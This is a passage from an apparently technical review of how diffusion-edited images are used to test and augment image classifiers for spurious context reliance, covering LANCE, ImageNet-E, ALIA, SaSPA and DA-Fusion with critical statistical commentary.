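ViT-B is a vision transformer, ConvNeXt is a more recent convolutional network than ResNet-50, and CLIP is used here as a classifier. All four models scored lower on the LANCE images, with drops ranging from 4.2 points (ConvNeXt) to 8.0 points (CLIP). Redrawing alone barely lowered the scores. Random word changes lowered ResNet-50's score by one point and didn't lower ConvNeXt's, but they account for about three quarters of CLIP's drop.

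LANCE's lead over random changes also depends on the metric. When ResNet-50 gets five guesses per image, it scores 92.96% on the LANCE images and 92.25% on the images with a random word changed, so the random changes are slightly harder. The same is true for CLIP.

To compare the five factors, Prabhu and colleagues measured how much each edit changed the probability that a model assigned to the correct label, counting increases and decreases equally. Background edits changed it most, followed by domain edits. Background edits probably repaint more of the picture than the other kinds, which may partly explain their larger effect.

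The researchers then grouped similar edits within each class and looked for the groups that changed ResNet-50's predictions most. Its confidence in "howler monkey" depended heavily on the colour of the background, and its confidence in "seat belt" on the type of vehicle. Its confidence in "dog sled" also depended on the dogs' breed. These findings are easier to trust than the overall drop because a person can look at the few pictures behind them. Prabhu and colleagues caution that an effect seen in one picture needs checking across the class before anyone calls it a bias.

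### How much of the drop comes from damaged labels?

If an edit removes the labelled object, the classifier should stop predicting the original label, but the test will count this as a weakness. The text check catches most such edits, but not all. For the class "space bar", LANCE turned a typewriter into a stapler, which has no space bar. For "miniskirt", it changed "woman" to "middle-aged woman", and the diffusion model changed her clothes as well.

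Prabhu and colleagues asked 15 people to rate 50 edited images, ten for each factor. The raters judged the original label still plausible in 95% of cases overall, 99% for adjective edits, and 93% for background and domain edits.

Those are high scores, but the drop they need to explain is small. Suppose 5% of the edited images no longer show the labelled object and the classifier gets all of these wrong. Without the damage, ResNet-50 would have got about 79.86% of them right, so the damage costs it

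$$0.05 \times 79.86 \approx 4.0 \text{ points}$$

out of a drop of 5.8. The same calculation gives 4.3 points for ViT-B, out of 6.4, and 2.8 for CLIP, out of 8.0. For ConvNeXt it gives 4.3 points, which is the entire drop.

This is a rough estimate from only 50 images, not a result from the paper. The true share of damaged labels could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 15%, so the damage could explain very little of the drop or all of it. The estimate may be too high because a classifier will sometimes predict the original label even when the edit has damaged it. Some of the original photographs may also have had doubtful labels already, and the raters saw these photographs but judged the labels only on the edited versions. The estimate may instead be too low because the raters judged whether each label was plausible, which is a lower bar than whether it was correct.

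### What the controls leave open

The redrawn photographs are good evidence that Stable Diffusion's compression and the small errors of inversion don't noticeably hurt these classifiers. But this control doesn't test whether edits make labels wrong, because it leaves the caption unchanged and nothing prompts the model to remove the object.

The plain redraw is also a weak control for visual artefacts. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far one set of images is from another, is 13.6 from the originals for the redrawn photographs and 55.4 for the LANCE images. Replacing a kitchen with a thunderstorm requires the diffusion model to generate much more new content, which may leave traces that a plain redraw does not. The random-word images are a better control because they are almost as far from the originals (51.6). ResNet-50 drops only one point on them, so artefacts probably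 explain little of its drop on the LANCE images. They could explain more of the drops for ViT-B and CLIP.

Another problem is the mix of classes. LANCE reports the accuracy on all edited images minus the accuracy on all originals:

$$\Delta\text{acc} = \frac{1}{|T'|}\sum_{(x',y)\in T'} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x')=y\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(x,y)\in T} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x)=y\big]$$

Here $T$ is the set of originals, $T'$ is the set of edited images, and each sum counts correct answers. The originals have 50 photographs per class, but the edited images are not balanced in this way, because the program produced many more usable edits for some classes, such as "swimming cap", than for others, such as "hockey puck". All the models also struggled with the edited images of swimming caps. If that class was already harder than average before editing, part of the drop comes from testing the models on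 a larger share of swimming caps. Comparing each edited image with its own original would remove this problem.

Chance could also account for part of the drop. Each percentage for the original photographs matches a whole number of images out of 576, so the researchers seem to have scored 576 of the 750. With 576 images in one set and 781 in the other, a difference of 5.8 points has a margin of error of roughly 4 to 5 points either way. All four models did worse, but they were tested on the same pictures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent tests would be.

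Other evidence, including Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds, shows that the classifiers do use the context. But LANCE's headline numbers cannot measure how much they use it.

### Tests that fix the change in advance

LANCE's main attraction is that it proposes its own changes. If a researcher chooses the change instead, it becomes easier to protect the object.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, edited photographs of animals that came with a mask of the animal. Their program adds noise to each photograph and then removes it, using the mask to hold the animal fixed so that only the background can change. A positive value of a number λ pushes the background towards more texture, measured by adding up the amplitudes in the image's Fourier transform, and a negative value pushes it towards less. At λ = 0 the program only adds and removes noise, which serves as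 the control.

The table shows how many points of accuracy each change cost four of the sixteen models.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Redrawn only | Plainer background | Busier background | Random background | Adversarial background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.69% | 1.97 | 7.30 | 13.35 | 13.34 | 29.92 |
| ViT-B | 95.38% | 0.83 | 5.32 | 8.43 | 10.98 | 26.60 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 96.42% | 0.69 | 3.75 | 4.86 | 6.04 | 16.49 |
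| CLIP, no further training | 80.01% | 4.88 | 11.56 | 15.28 | 20.09 | 36.14 |

The main figure, an average drop of 9.23 points, is for busier backgrounds. Li, Chen and colleagues expected objects to be easier to see against plainer backgrounds, but every model in the table did worse on those too. The models may have been relying on the old background, which the edit removed, or the steering may have left artefacts that the λ = 0 control does not have.

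Because the animal's pixels stay nearly the same, incorrect labels are a much smaller problem than in LANCE, but the test is narrower. It needs a mask for every photograph, and the researchers used only animals because animals appear in nature without messy backgrounds. It also measures how busy or unfamiliar backgrounds affect a classifier in general, so it doesn't identify which scene a classifier associates with which label. Building on the result, the researchers replaced backgrounds at random while training a ResNet-50, and its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.0% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and from 83.7% to 85.0% on ImageNet-E.

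Other fixed test sets followed. *ImageNet-D* (2024) consists of generated pictures with varied backgrounds, textures and materials. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) extends this kind of testing to networks that outline objects instead of naming them.

*Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) lets the user name a change, such as "in the grass" or "at night". It generates new pictures from scratch instead of editing existing ones, so its results with plates are a useful warning for anyone who tests classifiers on generated images.

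An ImageNet classifier scored 2% on images that plain Stable Diffusion generated from the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass". The plates in these images were nearly always empty, whereas ImageNet's usually have food on them. The researchers then used textual inversion to teach the diffusion model a new "word" for each ImageNet class from that class's own photographs. With plates that matched ImageNet's, accuracy was 90% without the grass and 75% with it. When they asked for empty plates of the same kind, accuracy fell to 6%. Photographs of a real plate, with and without food, on a table and in the grass, confirmed that the missing food had caused the low scores.

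The classifier did depend on context, but the context was the food, not the grass. Someone who trusted the 2% and added pictures of plates on lawns to the training set would have fixed the wrong problem. This risk is lower with LANCE because each edit starts from a real photograph, but the diffusion model still redraws the whole picture and may change more than the caption edit called for.

Vendrow and colleagues used the system to make a benchmark with 23 kinds of change, and tested many classifiers on it. Models that were more accurate on ordinary pictures also tended to be more accurate on new backgrounds such as grass. Their advantage was much smaller when the lighting changed, so a new model's higher overall accuracy is weaker evidence that it can handle dusk than that it can handle a new background.

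### Newer models and better checks

The classifiers in the 2023 tests are several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. More recent stress tests mostly test vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee et al., 2025) started with 55,911 multiple-choice questions, of which GPT-4o got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious correlation, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. In one, the model might answer that it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella, even though the sun is visible. For each case, GPT-4o wrote two scene descriptions with the same correct answer, one with the misleading feature and one without. Stable Diffusion generated ten images from each description, and people checked them. The researchers kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models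 scored at least 30 points higher without the feature.

On the pictures with the misleading feature, o4-mini scored 51.5%, o3 50.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 37.4%, compared with 40.7% for guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, o3 scored 85.5%. The gaps are large partly because the researchers selected cases that produced them. The 124 cases are about 0.2% of the questions they started from, so the benchmark shows that such failures exist in strong models, but not that they are common. The scores of o3 and Claude are better evidence than GPT-4o's, because neither model was used to select the cases. The pictures were generated from scratch rather than edited, but both versions come from the same generator, so its quirks should affect them about equally.

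Other papers edit test images with newer models. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) has a vision-language model explain its answer, then edits the feature named in the explanation to test whether the answer depended on it. The instructions for the editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, have to state what must stay the same as well as what should change. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) runs the same kind of test with FLUX.2 and Gemini Image. It also aligns the edited picture with the original and checks whether the changes fall inside a mask of the region that was supposed to change. LANCE had no such check, and because its CLIP score is for the whole picture, a change in the wrong place can still pass.

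Even new editors fail often. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), only 110 of 302 attempts to make pictures that contradict what models expect to see were usable for the counting questions. Gemini also regenerated the unedited pictures, so that both sets came from the same image model. LANCE's redrawn photographs use the same idea and have the same limits.

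Checking whether a test finds the right dependence is harder, because for most models nobody knows the right answer. To get around this, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built 130 models with known flaws. Each model combines an object detector with a second detector for some attribute, such as a beach setting, and lowers its score when the attribute is missing. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet then tries to find the flaw. It forms a hypothesis, generates and edits pictures to test it, and checks its conclusion on new pictures with and without the suspected attribute. If the scores don't differ as predicted, it starts another round. In one example, it began with "teddy bears in educational settings" and narrowed this to teddy bears that a child is playing with.

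The agent's answers improved with these extra rounds. It also found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians. Nobody knows everything those two models depend on, so the results on the 130 built models are better evidence. But the flaw in a built model is cleaner than it would be in a trained network, where dozens of weak dependencies overlap. The agent's final check also uses newly generated pictures, so an empty plate could mislead it too.

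### Edits that change too little

Edits that make an image's label wrong overstate how much a classifier depends on context. Edits that leave the old background in place understate it, because the context the classifier relies on is still there.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) measured both kinds of failure on data sets with known object masks and backgrounds. An inpainting model made the edits, and a vision-language model filtered them. Accepted edits damaged the object in at most 0.3% of cases, but only 14% to 43% of them switched the background from one type to the other. In a test built from these edits, a classifier that used only the background would change its answer on at most 43% of the images, so it would seem to rely on the object more often than not. Similarly, LANCE's raters scored background edits 3.3 out of 5 for making the requested change, the lowest of the five factors.

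Alavi also found that the choice of control can decide the result. His method edits a suspected context and tests whether the classifier's output moves more than it does under harmless changes, such as flips, crops and small colour shifts. The test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as swapping one background for another of the same type, because any large edit moved the output more than a flip did. When he used placebo edits as the control instead, the false alarms fell to zero, although he made this change after seeing the first results. The equivalent control for LANCE would be to replace a kitchen with another kitchen.

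For damaged labels, Alavi recommends auditing a random sample of accepted edits and allowing for the errors that the audit could have missed. A spotless audit of 50 edits still leaves room for a damage rate of about 5.8%, at the usual 95% confidence. If $\Gamma$ is the share of accepted edits that change the classifier's answer and $\delta$ is the share that damage the label, then the true share on undamaged edits lies between two limits:

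$$\frac{\Gamma - \delta}{1-\delta} \;\le\; \Gamma_{\text{undamaged}} \;\le\; \frac{\Gamma}{1-\delta}$$

Alavi uses the upper limit to certify that a classifier is robust. Showing that a classifier depends on the context requires the lower limit, which assumes that every damaged picture changed the classifier's answer. With $\Gamma$ at 10% and $\delta$ at 5.8%, the lower limit is 4.5% and the upper limit is 10.6%. Neither limit corrects for edits that left the old background in place, which have to be found by checking the background itself.

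## How does ALIA work, and what did it gain?

If an edit damages the gull in a training image, the network learns from it and nobody notices, whereas in a test image the damage produces a wrong answer that somebody can investigate. A method that trains on edited images therefore has to choose the scenes, make the edits and discard the bad results without a person checking thousands of pictures. ALIA (Automated Language-guided Image Augmentation) does this with existing captioning, language and image models. Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023) designed it in *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation* for specialised tasks such as identifying rare animals, where training photographs are scarce and show little variety in weather or location.

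### Where the settings come from

ALIA first uses BLIP, a captioning model, to caption every image. GPT-4, a language model, then condenses a sample of the captions into fewer than ten short descriptions of settings, leaving out anything specific to one class. For CUB, a collection of bird photographs sorted by species, the seven settings include "perched on a fence", "standing by the waters edge" and "interacting with flowers". ALIA adds the class name to each setting, so a photograph of a sage thrasher gets the prompt "a photo of a Sage Thrasher bird perched on a fence".

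In the paper, ALIA samples 200 captions, but the published code draws only 20 to stay within the language model's input limit. Dunlap and colleagues encourage others to develop a better approach, and rare contexts are a good reason to do so. If 1% of the photographs show a context, a random sample of 20 captions misses it 82% of the time, and a sample of 200 about 13% of the time.

Because the settings have nothing to do with class, ALIA can apply all of them to every class and so fill groups that have no training images. Suppose the training set has only landbirds in forests and waterbirds on lakes. GPT-4 lists both settings from the captions, and ALIA edits some landbirds onto lakes and some waterbirds into forests. Nobody has to know that these groups were missing. But ALIA mostly recombines settings from the captions, so if every training photograph shows daylight, GPT-4 is unlikely to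 list night.

Dunlap and colleagues present ALIA as a method that captions the training set, and they did this for CUB and Waterbirds. For iWildCam, a set of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, they instead took the settings from empty pictures at the test locations. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024), which uses ALIA as a baseline, describes it as starting from example images of the test distribution. That description fits only the iWildCam experiment out of the three.

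Using those empty pictures is defensible, because anyone who mounts a camera at a new site can collect frames without animals before the study begins, and such frames contain no labels that could leak. But the pictures gave ALIA information about the test scenery that plain augmentation cannot use. The iWildCam result therefore measures how well editing works when the target scenery is already known.

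### Editing and filtering

Dunlap and colleagues edited the iWildCam and CUB photographs with image-to-image editing, the version of SDEdit that takes a prompt, and the Waterbirds photographs with InstructPix2Pix. They made twice as many edits as there were training images, which took two to seven hours per data set, and then applied two filters to the results.

A semantic filter built on CLIP removes the obvious failures by comparing each edited image with several short captions. *Advancing Fine-Grained Classification by Structure and Subject Preserving Augmentation* (Michaeli and Fried, 2024) reuses this filter and gives an example for cars. One caption names a car, while the others describe only an object, a scene, an unspecified photo or an all-black photo. The filter keeps an edit only if CLIP matches it to the car caption.

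A confidence filter is meant to catch subtler failures. It relies on a classifier $f$ trained in the ordinary way on the original images, where $f_y(x)$ is the probability that this classifier gives to class $y$ for image $x$. Each class gets its own threshold, which is the average probability that the classifier gives to the correct label on that class's $n_y$ training images:

$$t_y = \frac{1}{n_y}\sum_{i:\,y_i=y} f_y(x_i)$$

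If the classifier's top answer for an edited image $x'$ is $\hat y$, the filter deletes the edit when

$$f_{\hat y}(x') \;\ge\; t_{\hat y}$$

ALIA discards edited images that a classifier labels confidently, whether the label is right or wrong. If the label is right, Dunlap and colleagues assume that the edit barely changed the photograph and adds nothing new. If it is wrong, they assume that the edit damaged the object.

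### What the confidence filter deletes

These assumptions are reasonable for a classifier that relies on the object, but ALIA's classifier was trained on the same biased data that the edits are supposed to correct. For example, a classifier trained only on waterbirds on water and landbirds on land might be given three edits of an image of a gull over the sea.

- If the sea is still there, the classifier is confident that it sees a waterbird. The filter deletes the edit, and rightly so.
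- If the gull is intact and the forest behind it is convincing, the classifier may be confident that it sees a landbird. The filter then deletes a correct edit as a damaged one.
- If the forest is half finished, or the scene is neither forest nor water, the classifier is unsure and the edit stays.

The filter can thus remove the best edits along with the worst and keep those in between.

How often this happens depends on the threshold. A network that fits its training images almost perfectly has an average confidence close to 1, so the filter deletes only edits that the network classifies as confidently as its training images. Some good edits will pass. Kirichenko and colleagues showed experimentally that a network trained without any exceptions to the correlation still has features for the bird, and these should lower its confidence somewhat.

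But the edits that the filter wrongly deletes are also the most useful for training. With two classes and a threshold of 0.98, for instance, the classifier assigns the true label a probability above 0.02 on every edit that the filter keeps, so the loss on each is below $-\ln 0.02 \approx 3.9$. The filter removes the edits with a higher loss, which on a biased data set include waterbirds that the classifier mistakes for landbirds only because of the forest background.

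The paper gives the rule for setting the thresholds, but not their values or the number of edits each filter removed. For Waterbirds, Dunlap and colleagues made about 2,278 edits and wanted enough left after filtering to match the 839 real images in their comparison. If they had enough, the filters removed at most about 63% of the edits. Counting the deleted edits separately for each group would show whether the fault occurs in practice.

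The closest evidence is an ablation that adds the parts of the method one at a time. The edits in the first row use a generic prompt written by a person, such as "an iNaturalist photo of a { } in nature" for Waterbirds, where { } is the class name. The Waterbirds column shows class-balanced accuracy.

| Edits made with | iWildCam | CUB | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic prompt | 79.92 ± 4.22% | 71.02 ± 0.47% | 63.64 ± 1.43% |
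| ALIA's settings | 82.57 ± 2.19% | 71.25 ± 0.86% | 70.22 ± 0.53% |
| ALIA's settings and both filters | 84.87 ± 1.92% | 72.70 ± 0.10% | 71.40 ± 1.85% |

The filters added 2.3 points on iWildCam, 1.5 on CUB and 1.2 on Waterbirds. The differences between these gains are well within the noise, so the smaller gain on Waterbirds, where the filter's assumptions are weakest, may be due to chance. The table doesn't separate the effect of the confidence filter from that of the CLIP filter.

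Michaeli and Fried measured the effect of filtering separately, but they used images from their own generator and a task without a deliberate spurious correlation. When they trained on half of CompCars, a set of photographs of car parts, accuracy was 49.4% without a filter, 49.6% with ALIA's confidence filter and 49.8% with both of ALIA's filters. A stricter filter, which kept only the images that the original classifier labelled correctly, gave 47.4%, worse than no filter. On biased data, such a filter would mainly keep the birds whose background had not changed.

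On Waterbirds, naming specific settings in the prompts matters more than the filters. It raised accuracy by 6.6 points over the generic prompt, compared with 2.7 on iWildCam and 0.2 on CUB. This is likely because "in a bamboo forest" specifies a forest background for a waterbird, which the generic "in nature" does not.

### A bug and a change of data set

The figures in the table come from a corrected version of the paper. ALIA's project page still has the older claims that the method beats plain augmentation and text-to-image generation "by up to 15%" and often does better than adding the same amount of real data. The revised paper's October 2023 abstract includes neither claim.

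In between, Dunlap and colleagues posted a notice on their code repository saying that they had found a bug in checkpointing, the saving of copies of a network during training, and were rerunning the experiments. They didn't say in the notice how the bug affected the results.

The notice gives two outcomes of the reruns. Plain augmentation now beat ALIA on CUB. On Planes, a data set of two similar airliners with a spurious correlation between aircraft and background, text-to-image generation beat ALIA when the classifier was a ResNet-50. The notice also says that Waterbirds has replaced Planes because of "various issues" with Planes, which it doesn't specify.

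The researchers disclosed the replacement, which may well have been justified, and anyone can look up the reruns. But ALIA's main result on spurious correlations now comes from a data set chosen after ALIA had lost on the first one. The researchers also shaped the new data set themselves. The notice describes it as subsampled "to exaggerate the real data gains", meaning the gains from adding real photographs.

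The revised abstract also slightly overstates the results. It describes ALIA as surpassing traditional augmentation on fine-grained classification, but on CUB, ALIA did not beat the best traditional method.

### iWildCam: new places

Dunlap and colleagues used a subset of iWildCam with six kinds of animal and a class for empty frames. It has 6,052 training images and about 8,500 test images, and no camera location appears in more than one split. ALIA's backgrounds were a grassy field with trees and bushes, a dark forest, a large body of water in the middle of a field, and a dirt trail with twigs and branches.

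ALIA reached 84.87%, and the revised paper reports that it beat both plain augmentation and text-to-image generation. However, the test images come from only two camera locations, and their mix of animals is very different from the training mix. Impala make up 54% of the test images but only 16% of the training images. Empty frames make up 37% of the training images, 71% of the validation images and less than 2% of the test images. A method can therefore gain a lot by predicting "impala" more often, even if it has not learned to ignore the background. Testing at more locations would help distinguish these two explanations.

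ALIA's accuracy also depends heavily on how strongly it edits the photographs. Accuracy was 76.11% at an edit strength of 0.3 and a guidance scale of 5.0, compared with 84.87% at a strength of 0.6 and a guidance scale of 7.5. This gap of almost 9 points is larger than the combined gain from better settings and filtering in the ablation. Dunlap and colleagues conclude that strong edits are worthwhile, because they change the context more and the filters remove many of the failures.

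The exact settings are uncertain because the paper's text and its list of settings disagree. The list gives a strength of 0.4 and a guidance scale of 5.0 for iWildCam, and 0.6 and 7.5 for CUB. Under Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, the weight on the original photograph is 0.77 at a strength of 0.3, 0.65 at 0.4 and 0.40 at 0.6, so these strengths would produce quite different edits. The 9-point gain came from a small increase in strength if the list is right, or from a large increase, possibly helped by the higher guidance scale, if the text is right. Either way, someone applying ALIA to a new data set can't simply copy the settings.

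The choice of editor mattered about as much. When Dunlap and colleagues rewrote the prompts as instructions for InstructPix2Pix, accuracy was 76.23 ± 4.78%. Its edits often looked unrealistically airbrushed or lost most of the original picture. The researchers suspect this is because InstructPix2Pix learned mainly from stylistic changes to artistic images, which have little in common with wildlife camera photos.

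### CUB: no missing contexts

CUB serves as a control because its training and test photographs show birds in the same kinds of places. The training set has 4,994 images. Text-to-image generation, ALIA and real data each add 1,000 images, while CutMix and RandAugment alter the existing ones. RandAugment applies random rotations, shears and colour changes.

| Training data | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|
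| Original images only | 69.16% |
| With CutMix | 69.21% |
| With RandAugment | 72.89% |
| With text-to-image generation | 70.56% |
| With ALIA | 72.17% |
| With real images | 73.75% |

ALIA gained 3.0 points, about two thirds of what the same number of new photographs gained. RandAugment gained 3.7 points without the six hours of image generation that ALIA needed. In the ablation, ALIA reached 72.70%, which is still below RandAugment. CUB's validation set is the same as its test set, so the researchers chose the training settings that scored highest on the test images. This makes all six figures somewhat optimistic, and differences of a point or less mean little.

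Accuracy rose until ALIA had added about 1,000 edited images, or 20% of the original training set, and then began to fall. With images generated from text alone, it fell almost immediately, and by 2,000 images it was lower than when training on the original set alone. Dunlap and colleagues attribute this to a difference in style. The network begins to fit the look of the generated images, and edited photographs stay closer to real ones.

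### Waterbirds without exceptions

The Waterbirds experiment is the one that bears directly on spurious correlations. Its data set differs a lot from the standard benchmark.

| Split | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 874 | 0 | 0 | 265 | 1,139 |
| Validation | 467 | 0 | 0 | 133 | 600 |
| Extra real images | 0 | 650 | 189 | 0 | 839 |
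| Test | 2,255 | 2,255 | 642 | 642 | 5,794 |

The two majority groups are a quarter of their usual size, and both minority groups are empty. The validation set has no minority birds either, so a classifier that uses only the background scores 100% on it. Choosing training settings with this set therefore favors classifiers that rely on the background. This setup is harder than the standard benchmark, where the validation set is balanced, and closer to what Sagawa and colleagues expect in practice.

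Dunlap and colleagues compare ALIA with adding 839 real images, which are unusually good training data. According to the repository, these images are the 5% of exceptions in the standard training set, but that set has only 240 exceptions. The total matches if the extra images also include the minority birds from the standard validation set, 466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on land. With all 839 images added, 43% of the landbirds are on water and 42% of the waterbirds are on land. The comparison therefore shows what an almost balanced training set would achieve, and few people with a biased data set could collect one.

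Image-to-image editing worked better than InstructPix2Pix on iWildCam but failed on Waterbirds. In the random samples that Dunlap and colleagues show, every bird is badly corrupted or gone. The listed edit strength for Waterbirds is only 0.3, which should preserve most of the photograph. Perhaps the birds were too small to survive the editing, or the seams around the pasted cut-outs caused the model to make errors. InstructPix2Pix produced usable edits on Waterbirds. The researchers advise checking the edits of several methods on one's own data first.

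ALIA reached a class-balanced accuracy of 71.40%, about 7 points above the other augmentation methods but below the run with real images. The paper describes ALIA as about as accurate as the other methods on the two groups present in training, so the gain came from the groups missing from training.

How well does the classifier do on those groups? Each class in the test set is spread evenly over land and water, so class-balanced accuracy is the mean of the four group accuracies. If the classifier gets 95% on average for the two groups it saw in training, its average for the two missing groups must be

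$$2 \times 71.4 - 95 \approx 48\%$$

The same calculation gives about 34% for a method that scores 7 points lower. The 14-point gain on the missing groups is substantial, but the classifier is still wrong about half the time when a bird is in an unfamiliar place. Its worst-group accuracy, which the paper does not report, could be even lower.

ALIA falls short of the real images partly because it doesn't target the missing groups. Of the seven settings GPT-4 produced for Waterbirds, three are on land (a bamboo forest, a snowy forest and a tree stump in the woods), three are on or near water (a lake, a beach and open water with a city skyline), and one is a car window. A waterbird that ALIA edits into a lake scene stays in its original group. If ALIA used all settings equally often and kept the original proportions of the two classes, about 360 of the 839 added images would belong to a missing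 group, and only about 84 of those would be waterbirds on land. The true number is probably lower, because some edits fail to change the background and the confidence filter may delete some successful ones.

Dunlap and colleagues similarly acknowledge that ALIA does much worse on this data set than the best existing methods, and they suggest changing it to find combinations of class and setting that are rare in the training data and generate more images of them. Several later methods do this. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* describes ALIA as "open-loop" because it never adjusts its prompts based on the images it has generated or the classifier's errors.

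### What others got from ALIA

Michaeli and Fried ran ALIA on five complete data sets without a deliberate spurious correlation: aircraft models (Aircraft), car parts (CompCars), car models (Cars), CUB, and textures (DTD). For each data set, they picked the plain augmentation with the highest validation accuracy and combined it with the generated images. The last column shows results for their own method, SaSPA (Structure and Subject Preserving Augmentation).

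| Data set | Best plain augmentation | With ALIA | With SaSPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 84.9% | 83.1% | 86.6% |
| CompCars | 72.6% | 72.9% | 76.2% |
| Cars | 92.7% | 92.6% | 93.8% |
| CUB | 82.5% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
| DTD | 69.7% | 69.1% | 71.9% |

ALIA lowered accuracy on four of the five. It was also slightly less accurate than plain augmentation on two other datasets, pets (92.7% against 92.9%) and dog breeds (82.8% against 83.9%). Michaeli and Fried were testing a competitor to their own method and may have put less effort into tuning it. But most of these differences are small, and the result on CUB agrees with the revised ALIA paper. When the training set has no missing contexts to fill, ALIA's edits seem to help little and occasionally do some harm.

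### SaSPA starts from an outline

Edited photographs tend to keep the original background. To address this, SaSPA generates new pictures that share only an outline with the original.

1. GPT-4 writes 100 prompts for the general class, such as "airplane", with instructions to vary the surroundings, the weather and the time of day. It sees no captions. The program then inserts the exact type, such as a Boeing 767-200.
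2. An edge detector reduces a real photograph to a line drawing.
3. ControlNet, an add-on that makes a diffusion model follow a drawing, generates a new picture from the drawing and a prompt. The underlying model, BLIP-diffusion, also receives a different photograph of the same type as a guide to colour and texture.
4. ALIA's CLIP filter removes pictures that don't show the general class. A second filter removes those for which the correct type is not among the ten most likely answers of a classifier trained on the original images.
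5. During training, the program swaps each real photograph for a generated one with a probability of 40%, or 10% on CUB.

When SDEdit edits a photo of an aircraft on grass, the background tends to stay green, because noise destroys large areas of colour last. An edge map contains the outlines of the windows and engines but no colour, so the model can replace the grass with tarmac. The edge detector runs on the whole photograph, though, so the map also includes the horizon and any buildings, which limit how much the model can change the background.

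On the Aircraft photographs, the average perceptual distance between an original and its edited version (0 means no change) was 0.24 for ALIA and 0.55 for SaSPA. The prompts seem to matter less. When Michaeli and Fried gave the same generator ALIA's prompts instead of their own, accuracy with half the training data fell from 78.3% to 78.2% on Aircraft and from 88.7% to 88.1% on Cars.

### Airliners on grass and tarmac

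Michaeli and Fried tested SaSPA on a spurious correlation using the Planes data set, which Dunlap and colleagues had abandoned. The task is to tell an Airbus from a similar-looking Boeing. Of the 409 training images, 227 have only sky behind the aircraft. The remaining Airbuses are all on a road surface (70 images), and the remaining Boeings are all on grass (112 images). The 707 test images include 51 Airbuses on grass and 104 Boeings on a road surface, the two groups missing from the training set.

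| Test images | Plain augmentation | Real Guidance | ALIA | SaSPA without the reference photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71.0% | 71.7% | 71.8% | 73.0% |
| Groups seen in training | 88.2% | 86.9% | 84.9% | 81.9% |
| Missing groups | 10.2% | 17.7% | 25.1% | 41.5% |

Real Guidance is SDEdit at a strength of 0.15, while ALIA uses a strength of around 0.5. The more a method changes the photograph, the better the classifier does on the missing groups and the worse it does on the groups it has seen. Michaeli and Fried think this is because larger changes reduce overfitting to the familiar backgrounds. For SaSPA, they report the version that generates with Stable Diffusion and without a reference photograph. That version had also scored higher on the full Aircraft set (87.4% versus 86.6%).

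Most of this doesn't show in the overall accuracy. The groups missing from training have 155 test images, and the classifier got about 16 of them right with plain augmentation, 39 with ALIA and 64 with SaSPA. But in the groups seen in training, it got about 35 fewer images right with SaSPA than with plain augmentation, so SaSPA's overall gain was only 2 points.

SaSPA's lead over ALIA on the missing groups is too large to be explained by the random choice of test images. But SaSPA's 41.5% accuracy on these groups is still below the 50% expected from guessing, so when the ground and the aircraft disagree, the classifier's predictions match the ground more often. Michaeli and Fried also chose their training settings on a validation set that includes 65 images from the missing groups, which makes it easier than the one in ALIA's Waterbirds experiment.

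The filters may explain part of the difference. SaSPA's confidence filter keeps an image if the correct label is among the classifier's ten most likely answers, but here there are only two possible answers. If Michaeli and Fried kept the limit at ten, the filter deleted nothing, and every convincing image of a Boeing on tarmac stayed in the training set. ALIA's filter may have deleted some of them. Running ALIA without its confidence filter would show how much of the gap that filter explains, but the comparison doesn't include that run.

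Keeping an object's outline preserves its class more reliably for aircraft than for birds, because airliners differ in shape, while many bird species differ mainly in the colours and patterns of their feathers. On CUB, SaSPA beat the next-best method, Real Guidance, by 0.4 points at the usual image size. At a higher resolution, it tied with the best other augmentation at 86.7%. In a separate comparison on CUB, it lost to CutMix by 0.3 points with a ResNet-50 and 0.8 with a vision transformer. Michaeli and Fried suspect that the generator gets the feather details wrong, and they concede that data sets like this might need some fine-tuning of the diffusion model on the training photographs.

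## What does DA-Fusion change in an image?

SaSPA probably gets feather details wrong because Stable Diffusion has learned little about individual species. DA-Fusion addresses this by teaching the diffusion model each class before it edits any photographs. *Effective Data Augmentation With Diffusion Models* (Trabucco, Doherty and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for tasks with only a few labelled images per class. A diffusion model can add variations that flips and rotations can't, such as a different brand of coffee mug. The researchers wanted more variety of every kind, so DA-Fusion treats the object and its context the same way.

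### One new word per class

DA-Fusion learns each class by textual inversion, which Vendrow and colleagues also used for their plates. The method gives the text encoder a made-up word, here ClassX, and adjusts that word's vector until the prompt "a photo of a ClassX" helps the diffusion model remove noise from photographs of that class:

$$\min_{w_1,\dots,w_C}\; \mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\; t,\; c(w_y)\big)\Big\|^2$$

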